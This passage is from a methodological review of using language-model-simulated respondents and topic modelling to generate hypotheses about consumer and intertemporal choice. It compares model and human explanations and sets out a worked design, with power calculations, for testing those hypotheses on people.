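This comparison is imperfect because the human reasons in the original experiments came from rating scales and statistical analysis, while the models' reasons came from free text. People often misreport their reasons, so if asked to explain, they might also have written that the logo looked professional. The ratings of ease are therefore better evidence of a difference between GPT-4o-mini and people than the word "professionalism" is. The human findings may also be unreliable, since they come from single experiments with 69 to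 220 participants, which Tsai and Lai did not repeat with people.

They tested whether the models would do better if told what the original studies had found. With the results in the prompt, GPT-5.4-mini reproduced six of the seven effects in the table. It also matched three of the five human explanations, counting both its ratings and its topics, up from at most one without the results. With JSON, the share of its main topic words that named the human explanation rose from 12.4% to 19.6%. GPT-4o-mini reproduced three effects and never matched more than one explanation.

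This may help a company that already has human data and wants to screen similar designs. It doesn't help discover new reasons, because the prompt supplied the reason that the topic model found.

### The same themes with different emphasis

A fairer comparison uses text from both people and models. In *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models*, France and Albinsson (2026) had 173 students at a university in the southeastern United States write up to four associations with each of five American cities. They collected the same number of responses from six language models, using five prompts and five temperatures. They fitted one structural topic model to the students' words and another to those of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with nine topics each.

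Both sets included crowds, high prices, Hollywood, food and nightlife, but the emphasis differed. "Casino", "casinos" or "gambling" was among the top words in four of the students' nine topics and in none of Gemini's. Gemini did mention casinos, but too rarely for the topic model to form a topic around them. Gemini had whole topics about Nashville's hot chicken and bachelorette parties, which were much less prominent among the students. Another of the students' topics combined famous people and homeless people, while "homeless" was not a top word in any of Gemini's.

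So the size of a topic in a model's text may greatly overstate or understate how common it is among people. France and Albinsson therefore recommend using such data to find possible associations, but not to estimate how many consumers hold them.

They had chosen this Gemini configuration because its words were about as varied as the students'. One of their measures of variety was entropy,

$$H = -\sum_w p_w \log_2 p_w$$

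where $p_w$ is the proportion of all words that are the word $w$. Entropy is high when a text uses many different words about equally often. But Gemini got much of its variety from invented compounds such as "walletemptying", "walletdraining" and "gumboscented". Suppose four students each write "expensive", and four runs of Gemini produce "expensive", "pricey", "walletemptying" and "walletdraining". The entropy is 0 bits for the students and 2 bits for Gemini, although all eight answers make the same complaint. Varied wording is therefore poor evidence that a model has produced varied reasons.

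The prompt may have caused some of this. The students were asked for "impressions, words, images, associations, or feelings", while the models were asked for "descriptive adjectives or short phrases" and, in this configuration, told to be creative. Compound adjectives are a natural response to that request. The high temperature of 1.8 probably contributed too. A better comparison would use the same wording for students and models and fit one topic model to all the answers.

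These answers are also associations rather than reasons for a choice. A student may think of casinos when asked about Las Vegas but decide not to go because of the cost of a hotel.

### Fixed lists of reasons

Kazinnik's *Bank Run, Interrupted*, published in *Management Science*, compares people's explanations of a decision with a language model's. In March 2025, 1,200 Americans imagined that a bank in their state was in trouble, that a popular social media user was urging everyone to withdraw their money, and that they had some deposits above the insured limit at a different bank. Each person saw one of eight versions of the story. In some versions, their own bank, the President or the head of the Federal Reserve offered reassurance, and in another, a friend had already withdrawn money. Participants decided whether to withdraw and then explained why, as did synthetic depositors played by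 Google's Gemma.

Kazinnik sorted the explanations from people and Gemma into eight shared factors, including deposit insurance, trust, financial constraints, panic and personal experience. For each factor, the *Online Appendix for “Bank Run, Interrupted”* gives an example from a person and one from Gemma, both for withdrawing and for staying. The examples show that people and Gemma each gave every kind of reason for either decision, but not how often, so a researcher couldn't use them to rank the factors.

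Sorting both sets of explanations by one list makes their counts easier to compare than using two separate topic models. But a fixed list cannot reveal a factor that isn't on it, and it can make different reasons look the same. Under "personal experience", one person wrote about past problems with their bank, while Gemma's example was a young depositor who mentioned having little financial experience. Among those who kept their money in the bank, one person remembered working at a bank during the rush for cash after 9/11, while Gemma wrote that it had "been through ups and downs". All four count as personal experience, but only the people described an event that could have shaped their decision. Topic modelling might have separated these explanations, but it might also have missed the difference because there were only a few such texts.

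The examples also suggest that Gemma relied more on the scenario than people did. Six of its eight explanations for staying cited reassurance from the bank, the President or the head of the Federal Reserve, while none of the eight human explanations did. People mentioned the lack of evidence in the post, or that it was about another bank. Sixteen selected examples can't establish a general difference, and some of these people may not have seen a reassuring message. Still, a topic about official reassurance in explanations like Gemma's could be an artefact of the prompt.

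A comparison of frequencies would also have to account for differences between the two samples. A quarter of the synthetic depositors had not finished high school, compared with about 1% of the human sample. Without weighting, this gap in education could explain a difference in how often people and Gemma mentioned financial constraints.

### Reasons for and against

Counting how often a reason comes up also doesn't show whether it is for or against the choice. Pandey and Jajoo (2026), in *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, recorded both. They showed 94 Indian women aged 22 to 40 three sunscreen concepts: an Ayurvedic one, one from a dermatologist and an expensive Korean one. The women rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to buy each one and explained why.

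Language models then coded each explanation for seven reasons, including price, trust in the evidence, natural ingredients and fit with a daily routine. Each reason received +1 if the woman cited it in favour of buying, −1 if she cited it against buying and 0 if she didn't mention it. The coding models weren't given the ratings.

Pandey and Jajoo tested whether the reasons improved predictions of the ratings. Predictions based only on the women's characteristics, their sunscreen habits and the product's features were off by 0.863 points on average. Adding the reasons reduced the error to 0.625, an improvement of 0.239 (95% interval 0.172 to 0.299). When the predictions also used each woman's ratings of how believable and how different the product was, adding the reasons reduced the error from 0.717 to 0.564.

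This shows that the reasons contain information about the ratings, but not that the reasons produced the ratings. The women wrote their explanations after rating the product, so they may have chosen some reasons to fit the rating.

Pandey and Jajoo then tested whether a model could supply the reasons. For 30 difficult cases, they gave a GPT-5 model the woman's characteristics, her habits, the product description and the list of seven reasons, but not her answers. They put the reasons it predicted into the formula they had fitted to the human reasons. They also ran two controls, one with no reasons and one that gave each woman reasons taken from other answers.

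| Reasons used | Average error in the rating |
|---|---|
| The woman's own | 1.278 |
| None | 1.760 |
| Shuffled between answers | 1.853 |
| Predicted by the model | 2.276 |

The model's reasons made the predictions worse here. The predictions were less accurate than always guessing 3 on the scale from 1 to 5, which can never be off by more than 2 points. The cases were chosen for their difficulty, so the result might be better for ordinary ones. But reasons from less restricted simulations, in which a model first wrote an answer as a consumer, also often made the predictions worse.

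A closer look at the 30 cases shows what went wrong. The model named 62.5% of the reasons that the women had given, but only 21% of the reasons it named were ones they had given. Together these figures imply that it listed about three times as many reasons as the women did. The two lists had an average overlap of 0.20 on the measure

$$I = \frac{|A_{\text{woman}} \cap A_{\text{model}}|}{|A_{\text{woman}} \cup A_{\text{model}}|}$$

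which divides the number of reasons on both lists by the number on either. If a woman mentions only price, and the model lists price, evidence, natural ingredients, local fit and safety, the overlap is 1/5. In none of the 30 cases were the lists the same.

The model also tended to repeat the product's selling points. One woman doubted that plant-based ingredients could protect her skin, so natural ingredients and trust in the evidence each received a score of −1. A model given the same product description may list natural ingredients as a reason to buy, because the description presents them that way. A topic model would group both texts under natural ingredients and would not show that they disagree.

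Pandey and Jajoo had a model answer each question as a skeptic, as an enthusiast and as someone in between. Picking the best answer for each woman after seeing her rating gave much better predictions than averaging all the answers. The model could therefore produce a suitable answer for many of the women, but Pandey and Jajoo found no reliable way to pick it before seeing the rating.

The first ability may be enough for generating hypotheses. A researcher who wants a list of possible objections to a sunscreen doesn't need to know who holds each one. Goli and Singh's prompt asked for one participant's decision, so most of the explanations could repeat the most typical reasons. Asking for a skeptic's reasons as well would probably lengthen the list. The share of skeptical topics would then reflect how many skeptics the researcher had requested, so it couldn't be used to estimate how common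 skeptics are.

### Missing variation

A model can give the right average answer and still fail to show how people differ. Tsai and Lai measured this with the ratio

$$\text{SD ratio} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the model's answers}}{\text{standard deviation of people's answers}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the answers are equally spread out. Without extra evidence in the prompt, the four configurations averaged between 0.34 and 0.50. Because variance is the square of the standard deviation, even a ratio of 0.50 corresponds to only a quarter of the human variance. In one condition, all 35 respondents simulated by GPT-5.4-mini gave the sofa 7 points for durability.

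None of the usual remedies worked reliably. The assigned ages and genders made almost no consistent difference to the ratings. In the authenticity experiment, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1.5 left the spread narrow. Putting the original results in the prompt raised the ratio slightly for GPT-5.4-mini, to between 0.40 and 0.49, and lowered it for GPT-4o-mini, to about 0.3.

This matters for topic modelling because a theme must appear in enough texts to form a topic. Suppose one person in five distrusts a company and would mention this when rating its logo. Among 90 people, about 18 would mention it, which is enough to form a topic. But suppose a model plays a typical customer nearly every time and mentions distrust in only 2% of its explanations. Tsai and Lai set the minimum cluster size in BERTopic to five, and the chance that at least five of the model's 90 explanations would mention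 distrust is about 4%. The topic would usually be missing, even though distrust is one of the main things that divides these people.

More runs would help only if the model's explanations include the reason at least occasionally. About 40 of 2,000 explanations would mention distrust, so the topic might appear, but it would look a tenth as common as it is among people.

However, a narrow spread of ratings can come from a wide range of reasons. Two people can both give a sofa 7 points, one because it looks soft and the other because it looks well made. Some of the spread in human ratings also comes from inattention and error, and isn't worth reproducing. Judging what the models lack therefore requires knowing how much of the variation among people is stable.

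### Predicting the majority

The strongest evidence in favour of language models comes from *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026), which measured this. Americans read pairs of short life stories and chose the life they would prefer for themselves. The stories covered work, family, friendships and death, and the researchers randomly varied details such as income and age at death. The main analysis uses 29,748 choices by 2,907 people. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs before the human results were online, so it couldn't have learned them in training.

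GPT-5.4's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. The choices of two people who saw the same pair had a correlation of 0.22. The correlation between GPT-5.4's choice and a person's was 0.33 when the model answered directly and 0.36 when it reasoned first.

A model can agree with people more often than they agree with one another just by always choosing the majority answer, so this result doesn't mean that GPT-5.4 understands individuals better than they understand one another. Suppose 80% of people prefer life A to life B. Two people picked at random will agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. A model that always chooses A will agree with a random person 80% of the time, even with no information about how people differ.

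Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that this is close to what happened. They asked some people about the same pair again four weeks later, and the correlation between the two choices was 0.49. They infer from these figures that people answered at random about 30% of the time, and that on average 20% of people truly preferred the life the majority rejected. GPT-5.4 chose the majority's preferred life in an estimated 86% of pairs when it answered directly and 92% when it reasoned first. Both GPT-5.4 estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of about 12 percentage points.

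The repeated choices also help estimate how much of the variation among people is noise. If a correlation of 0.49 also held for ratings of logos and sofas, about half of the variance among people would be stable, and the standard deviation of the stable part would be √0.49, or 0.7, times the total. That is well above the 0.34 to 0.50 that Tsai and Lai found for models, and the models' figures include random variation too. Inattention alone is therefore unlikely to explain why the models' answers varied less than people's, although the two studies used different tasks and models.

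GPT-5.4 also weighed the circumstances in the stories similarly to people. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimated how much income would make up for the difference between one story's circumstances and another's. When GPT-5.4 answered directly, its valuations of the 28 basic stories accounted for 84% of the variation in the human ones, and its valuations of a longer life and of hardship at work were within 50% of people's. When it reasoned first, that share fell to 58%, and those two valuations differed from people's by 50% to 150%. Reasoning made GPT-5.4 slightly better at predicting choices but worse at matching how people weigh one consideration against another. Topic modelling requires the reasoning text, so it can only be applied to the version whose trade-offs were further from people's.

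The study compared choices and did not analyse what GPT-5.4 wrote. But its results give a reason to expect a recent model's explanations to mention much of what matters to most people, because it would be hard to predict the majority's choices so well without responding to similar features of the stories. The explanations are most useful for finding factors that affect nearly everyone in the same way. For example, if most people worry more about a payment the longer they wait for it, the explanations of a model that imitates the majority could show this.

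Differences between people are harder to predict. Abdel Haq and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and in another version added answers to eight questions about matters such as risk, money and patience. Neither meaningfully improved the results. If a model can't use a person's stated attitude to risk to predict that person's choices, its text is doubtful evidence about why German speakers might be more patient than English speakers. Goli and Singh's topic for risk could still correspond to something that matters to both groups, but the size of the difference between languages in GPT-4's text is little evidence of a difference between their speakers.

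## From a topic to an experiment with people

A topic such as "risk and uncertainty" can't be true or false, so researchers have to turn it into a claim before they can test it. GPT-4 wrote more about risk when the wait was longer. To get from there to an experiment, a researcher has to make four decisions:

1. Name the factor. The risk topic mixes the danger that nobody pays with the danger that the tokens lose their value. Suppose the researcher picks doubt about whether the later payment will arrive.
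2. State the direction. This doubt makes people take the earlier payment, and it matters more the longer the wait.
3. Say what would refute the claim. The claim fails if people become surer of a distant payment but no more willing to wait for it.
4. Find a way to vary the factor. The researcher could guarantee the payment to some participants and not to others.

Naming the topic needs the most care. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* describes a conflict between choosing a label that interests theorists and one that fits the texts. "Risk" connects to more theory than "nobody pays", but an experiment has to vary something specific. A guarantee of payment doesn't protect against inflation, so if it had no effect on people's answers, they might still be worried that the money will lose value.

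### Why the texts that suggested a claim can't test it

Researchers usually choose the number of topics, the stopwords and the labels after looking at the texts. If they then use the same texts to test whether a topic varies with the condition, they may mistake noise for an effect. Suppose a researcher fits 20 topics and tests each at the 5% level. If no topic varies with the condition and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Changing the stopword list and testing again raises that chance further.

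When the topics come from the experiment's own texts, one participant's result also depends on which conditions the others were in, unlike in most experiments. Replacing some explanations of long waits with explanations of short ones could change the topics, and therefore the risk share of an explanation that hasn't changed. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* shows that researchers then can't work out the bias or variance of their estimates without further assumptions.

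Its solution is to split the sample. With Goli and Singh's texts, this would work as follows:

1. Put half of the texts aside at random.
2. Use the other half to choose the stopwords, fit the topics, label them and write down the claim.
3. Freeze all of these choices.
4. Calculate the topic shares in the unused half and test the claim there, once.

With a structural topic model, the shares in the unused half should come from the words alone, without the conditions in the prior.

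Testing on half the texts makes the standard errors about 1.4 times as large as testing on all of them. Cross-validation wastes less data. Liang (2025) explains in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* that the researcher divides the data into several parts and holds out each part in turn to test what the other parts produced. This works well for an automatic procedure, but it would be awkward here because someone would have to label a new set of topics each time without remembering the last set.

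For claims about languages, the researcher should split the sample by language, because a random split would put each language's quirks in both halves. But with 22 languages, each half would have only about five with weak future-time reference, too few for a precise comparison.

If the risk topic also grows with the wait in the unused half of the sample, the researcher has confirmed a pattern in GPT-4's text, but this isn't evidence about people. An artefact of the prompt would also appear in both halves, since both come from the same prompt.

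### A worked example

Goli and Singh proposed testing hypotheses from their topics with human subjects, but they reported no such test in their paper. An experiment on the risk hypothesis could look like this.

Participants choose between $100 in one month and a larger sum later. The later payment comes 12 months after the earlier one for half of them and 36 months after it for the other half. At an interest rate of 50% a year, the later sums are $150 and about $338. Half of each group read that a bank already holds the money for both payments and will pay even if the research team no longer exists. The others read an equally long promise to keep their data private, which controls for the possibility that the guarantee affects choices just by making the researchers seem more trustworthy.

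The formula that Goli and Singh used to estimate discount rates shows what to expect. Suppose people believe that a payment has a chance $h$ of falling through in each year of waiting, and they value it in proportion to its chance of arriving. With an interest rate $i$, a discount rate $\delta$, a gap of $d$ months and noise $\mu$, the odds of waiting are

$$\frac{P(\text{later})}{P(\text{sooner})} = \left(\frac{(1+i)(1-h)}{1+\delta}\right)^{d/(12\mu)}$$

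A fully believed guarantee sets $h$ to zero. This raises the logarithm of the odds by $-\frac{d}{12\mu}\log(1-h)$, which is three times as much for a gap of 36 months as for one of 12. With $h$ = 10%, $\delta$ = 42% and $\mu$ = 0.5, the predicted shares of people who wait are:

| | 12-month gap | 36-month gap |
|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | 47% | 42% |
| Guarantee | 53% | 58% |

The guarantee adds 6 percentage points for the short gap and 16 for the long one. The hypothesis predicts this difference of 10 points, known as an interaction. An equal rise for both gaps would show that people like guarantees, but it wouldn't explain why they discount distant rewards more.

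How many people would this take? Consider first a simpler experiment with only two groups, in which 50% of one and 60% of the other choose to wait. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, each group needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.49}{0.01} \approx 385$$

people, or 770 in all. The interaction compares four shares, and the random error in each of them adds to the uncertainty. The sum in the brackets then has four terms and comes to about 0.99, so each of the four cells needs about 775 people. The total is roughly 3,100, four times as many as for the simpler experiment.

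An interaction of 5 points would need four times as many people, about 12,400. *This human study did not involve human subjects* cites the statistician Andrew Gelman's rule that an interaction takes 16 times the sample of a main effect. The rule applies when the interaction is half the size of the main effect, as it is here. A researcher with money for 800 participants should test the guarantee only for the long gap and accept that the result won't show whether the guarantee's effect depends on the length of the gap.

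After choosing, participants should estimate the chance that each payment would arrive. If the guarantee doesn't raise these estimates, the experiment hasn't tested the hypothesis. The guarantee might even lower them, because a promise that the bank will pay "even if the research team no longer exists" could make participants think of a risk they hadn't considered. If the estimates rise but the choices don't change, doubt about payment probably isn't an important reason for impatience, even if GPT-4 mentions it often.

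### Asking people for their thoughts

The experiment could also record whether people think about the risk at all. Psychologists have a procedure for this that resembles Goli and Singh's prompt. In *Asymmetric Discounting in Intertemporal Choice* (2007), Weber, Johnson and colleagues had 176 people consider a choice between a gift certificate today and one in three months, and list everything they were thinking before they chose.

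Weber and colleagues wanted to explain why people are less patient when asked to delay a payment than when offered the chance to speed one up. Half of the participants expected $50 today and could wait for more. The others expected $75 in three months and could take less today. A dollar in a year was worth 34 cents today to the first group and 57 cents to the second, which correspond to yearly discount rates of about 194% and 75%. Some people are therefore about as impatient as GPT-4 was when it answered without reasons, at least when the sums are small and one payment is immediate.

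Their explanation, query theory, is that people break the decision into separate questions, such as "Why should I take it now?" and "Why should I wait?", and answer them one after the other, starting with the question that favours the option they already have. The thoughts that come up first make it harder to remember thoughts that favour the other option, so the first option gets more support.

The lists fit this account. Thoughts in favour of taking the money immediately came earlier in the lists of people who expected it today, and made up 39% of their thoughts, compared with 28% in the other group. A measure that combined the number and order of such thoughts correlated at 0.54 with how steeply people discounted the future. Including it in a regression reduced the effect of the condition from 0.34 to 0.26, so the thoughts accounted for about a quarter of the effect.

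At this point, Weber and colleagues had roughly what a topic analysis can provide, a theme that varied with both the condition and the answer. To test whether the order of the questions affects patience, they set the order themselves in a second experiment with 112 people. Some participants had to list reasons in the order that is natural according to the theory, and the others in the opposite order.

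| Value today of a dollar in a year | Money expected today | Money expected later |
|---|---|---|
| Natural order | $0.28 | $0.63 |
| Opposite order | $0.41 | $0.48 |

With the opposite order, the remaining gap was not statistically significant. In the first experiment, people might also have listed thoughts to justify their decisions. A third experiment avoided this problem by replacing the lists with ready-made thoughts that people sorted after choosing, and its results also supported the theory. *Asymmetric Discounting of Gains and Losses* (Hardisty and Weber, 2011) extended the work to losses. There too, the differences between delaying and speeding up a payment disappeared when people listed their reasons in the opposite order.

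These results suggest a weakness in topic shares, which measure how much of a text deals with a theme but not where the theme appears. If GPT-4 starts with the risk in half of its explanations and ends with it in the other half, the two halves may have identical shares. A language model's earlier words influence its later ones, so order could matter for GPT-4 too, though for a different reason than in human memory. It would be easy to also record the first reason in each explanation.

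In the guarantee experiment, half of the participants could list their thoughts before choosing. The other half would choose without listing any, to show whether listing thoughts changes the choices. Those who listed thoughts could then mark which option each thought favours. In the first study by Weber and colleagues, participants' ratings of this kind had an average correlation of 0.88 with those of independent raters. If the hypothesis is right, the guarantee will reduce the number of thoughts about not being paid, mostly when the gap is long.

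Having a language model code the thoughts would be cheaper but could distort the result. *This human study did not involve human subjects* describes a simulation in which a model's labels were 90% accurate. A regression using those labels was off by roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Errors distort the result when they are more common in one condition than in another. People should therefore code a random sample of the thoughts, so that the researcher can estimate these errors and subtract them.

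### Does grammar make people impatient?

Goli and Singh also used their topics to explain why GPT-4 was less patient in languages that require a marker for the future. That explanation helps us understand people only if they show the same difference, and the evidence that they do is mixed.

*Endogenous language use and patience* (Keller, Kiss and Szakál, 2024) reviews research on language and patience. In Keith Chen's 2013 study, speakers of languages with weak future-time reference saved more, retired with more wealth, smoked less and were less likely to be obese. In a bilingual city, German-speaking children were more willing to wait for a reward than Italian-speaking ones. In 2023, Ayres and colleagues varied the language of the questions they asked bilingual people, who were more patient in the language with weak future-time reference.

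Two laboratory experiments, in Chinese and in German, changed only the tense of the instructions. Neither found an effect on patience. Keller and colleagues point out that this was a very slight change compared with speaking a language all one's life. Ayres and colleagues changed the whole language, but that changes much more than grammar. A question in another language may also bring to mind other people, places and habits.

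Keller and colleagues looked for the link within one language. Hungarian allows both the present and the future tense for future events, so they had nearly 3,500 students complete sentences beginning "At the weekend", "In summer" and "In ten years". The students also chose between 10,000 forints (about 25 euros) now and more in two weeks. In most of the samples, about a quarter used the present tense for the weekend and about 15% for ten years ahead. Keller and colleagues found no consistent difference in patience between students who used the present tense and those who didn't, although the first group should have been more patient if grammar affects patience. In the largest sample, of about 2,000 students, the estimated differences were between −0.02 and 0 on a scale where 1 means complete patience, with standard errors of 0.01.

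This is good evidence against a large effect, but the measure of patience was coarse. About 53% of the students fell into the most patient category, which centres on an extra 600 forints for waiting two weeks. Even the highest interest rate that Goli and Singh offered GPT-4, 200% a year, would add only about 430 forints over two weeks. The task therefore couldn't distinguish a student with a yearly discount rate of 5% from one with a rate of 200%. The measure of grammar was also less stable than a lasting habit should be. When Keller and colleagues shuffled the sentences, students used the present tense in the sentence about the weekend 25% of the time when it came first and 55% when it came last.

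Another series of experiments suggests why tense may matter little in choices like these. In *What You Are Getting and What You Will Be Getting*, Banerjee and Urminsky (2020) varied the tense within English in nine studies with 3,744 people. Whether a question said "get" or "will get" affected choices only when it gave no other information about timing. Even a vague hint about when the payment would come removed the effect.

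Goli and Singh's questions always gave the dates. Their English version offered "Receiving 1000 tokens in a month from now", which has no future tense. If GPT-4's patience depends on the type of language, the grammar of the English question can't be the reason. The difference might come from what people usually write about money in each language, or from the translations.

A topic can help describe how GPT-4's answers differ between languages. It can also suggest reasons unrelated to grammar, such as trust in banks, for real differences between groups of people. But it can't support the theory about grammar or explain a difference that may not exist in people. A researcher should establish that bilingual people answer Goli and Singh's questions differently in their two languages before running an experiment on the reasons.

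### Methods that start from the outcome

A topic model finds themes without using the option each text ended in. Much of what it finds may be unrelated to the choice, like the words about options and months in Goli and Singh's topics. Several newer methods use the outcome from the start.

Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, describe two of them. HypoGeniC shows a language model some labelled texts, has it propose hypotheses about what separates the groups, and adds new hypotheses based on the texts that the current ones misclassify. HypotheSAEs turns each text into features with a sparse autoencoder and then selects the features that best predict the outcome. For this it uses LASSO, a regression that sets most coefficients to zero:

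$$\hat\beta = \arg\min_\beta\ \ell(y, Z\beta) + \lambda \sum_m |\beta_m|$$

Here $Z$ contains the features of each text, $y$ is the outcome, $\ell$ measures the prediction error and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for using more features. For each selected feature, a language model then compares texts with and without it and describes the difference in a sentence, such as "mentions that the payer might not pay". This description is closer to a testable claim than a list of 20 word stems.

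Before applying these methods to explanations like GPT-4's, the researcher would have to remove the sentences that state the decision. Many of the explanations probably end with one, and the best predictor of choosing the early payment would be the sentence "I choose the early payment". Even then, a reason that predicts the choice may only be GPT-4's justification for it.

A feature can also predict the outcome because both depend on something else. In an example from Xu and colleagues, American politicians of one party mention national parks more often, but only because the parks are unevenly distributed across the states. In the tokens study, phrases like "three years" could predict the choice only because the length of the wait predicts it. Xu and colleagues therefore let the researcher name such background variables, called covariates, and offer two ways to account for them.

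One way to adjust for covariates is to subtract from each feature and each outcome its average among texts with the same covariates, and to give rare groups more weight. With the wait and the interest rate as covariates, this would compare only explanations of the same question. Another way is to let a feature have a different effect in each group, which is necessary when the effect reverses direction between groups. For example, writing about urgent needs might go with taking the money early when the wait is long, but with waiting when the wait is short, because GPT-4 then writes that the need is not urgent.

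They tested both on summaries of American bills, arranged so that the correct hypotheses were known. The scores measure the agreement between the texts that matched the recovered hypotheses and those that matched the correct ones, where 1 is perfect.

| | Plain LASSO | Averages subtracted, rare groups weighted | Separate effects by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant texts rare | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
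| Direction reverses | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.58 |

Each method helped only with the problem it was designed for. Simply asking GPT-4.1 to read a sample of texts and propose differences scored below 0.1 when the relevant texts were rare, even when the prompt included the covariates.

There is less evidence from people. Four experts rated, from 1 to 5, how helpful the hypotheses were for understanding speeches in Congress or mathematics lessons. Hypotheses that only the new method found averaged 3.10, and those that only plain LASSO found averaged 2.50. But each average covers just five hypotheses with two ratings each, and the experts did not judge whether the hypotheses were true. Xu and colleagues ran no experiment to test whether, for instance, students learn more when teachers have them explain concepts to one another.

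Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *COMPLLLM*, train a language model to pick out information that improves a decision beyond what an existing recommendation provides. They report that the selected information improved people's decisions in a controlled study of content moderation. The study tested whether the information was useful to people, and information can be useful without being the cause of anything.

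Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan's *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024) comes closer to a full cycle, though it uses photographs instead of text. They trained an algorithm to predict from mugshots which defendants a judge would jail, then generated pairs of faces for which its predictions differed. People shown the pairs described one difference as being well groomed and another as having a fuller face. Other people then rated real mugshots for these features, and judges had jailed defendants with either feature less often. This supported both hypotheses, although the result is still a correlation.

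Liang's review suggests a way to judge whether looking for hidden factors is worthwhile at all. The "completeness" of a theory is the share of the possible improvement in prediction that it achieves:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{error of a naive guess} - \text{error of the theory}}{\text{error of a naive guess} - \text{lowest possible error}}$$

The lowest possible error is the one that remains when a flexible algorithm makes the best use of the same information. In several studies of choices between gambles, the errors of established economic theories were close to this minimum. A better formula can't improve such predictions much, so researchers need to measure something new about the people or the situation. They could use topics to choose what to measure. If adding people's estimates of the chance of payment to the amounts and dates doesn't improve predictions of their choices,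 the risk topic does not correspond to a missing factor.

### When simulated answers are enough

All of these methods can produce hypotheses faster than anyone can test them on people, but *This human study did not involve human subjects* argues that researchers still need human data to confirm a hypothesis, either alone or combined with answers simulated by a language model in a way that corrects the model's errors. It accepts simulated participants for exploration, such as finding unclear instructions, choosing among possible designs or deciding which published results to check again.

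A model that matched human results in earlier studies won't necessarily match them in the next one. It may have seen the earlier studies in training, which researchers can rarely check for closed models. Its errors may also depend on the condition. Suppose a model overstates the share of people who wait by 5 percentage points when there is a guarantee and understates it by 5 points when there isn't. Its average across the two conditions is exactly right, but it overstates the effect of the guarantee by 10 points.

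Exploration has its own risks. In a replication of 156 experiments by Cui and colleagues, language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects that the original studies had found in people. But they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. Imagine a researcher who has 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and screens them with a model that has these rates. It would approve 81 of the true ones and 747 of the false ones. About 10% of the approved hypotheses would be true, the same as before the screening. (This is a pessimistic case. The two rates may come from different models, and some of the human studies may have missed real effects.)

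Goli and Singh's method is less exposed to this problem because it only needs the model to mention a relevant factor. But a researcher who picks the topic that varies most with the condition still relies on the size of a simulated effect. It would be safer to treat the topics as an unranked list and choose among them based on the findings of earlier studies of people and the cost of each experiment.

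Combining human and simulated answers avoids the bias but saves little. One approach, prediction-powered inference, has a model predict the answers of the $n$ people in the study and of a much larger number $N$ of similar imaginary people. The estimate of an average is

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y_n - \lambda\,(\bar f_n - \bar f_N)$$

where $\bar Y_n$ is the average of the real answers, $\bar f_n$ and $\bar f_N$ are the averages of the two sets of predictions, and $\lambda$ is larger when the predictions are more informative. Suppose 52% of the real participants wait. The model predicts 30% for these same people and 28% for the larger group, which suggests that the sample happens to be slightly more patient than the population. With $\lambda$ = 0.5, the estimate becomes 51%. The model's large underestimate of patience does no harm because only the difference between its two predictions matters.

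In one application, adding 100,000 predicted decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human decisions gave at most as much information as 11,275 human decisions alone. With a similar gain, the guarantee experiment would still need about 2,750 people, instead of 3,100.
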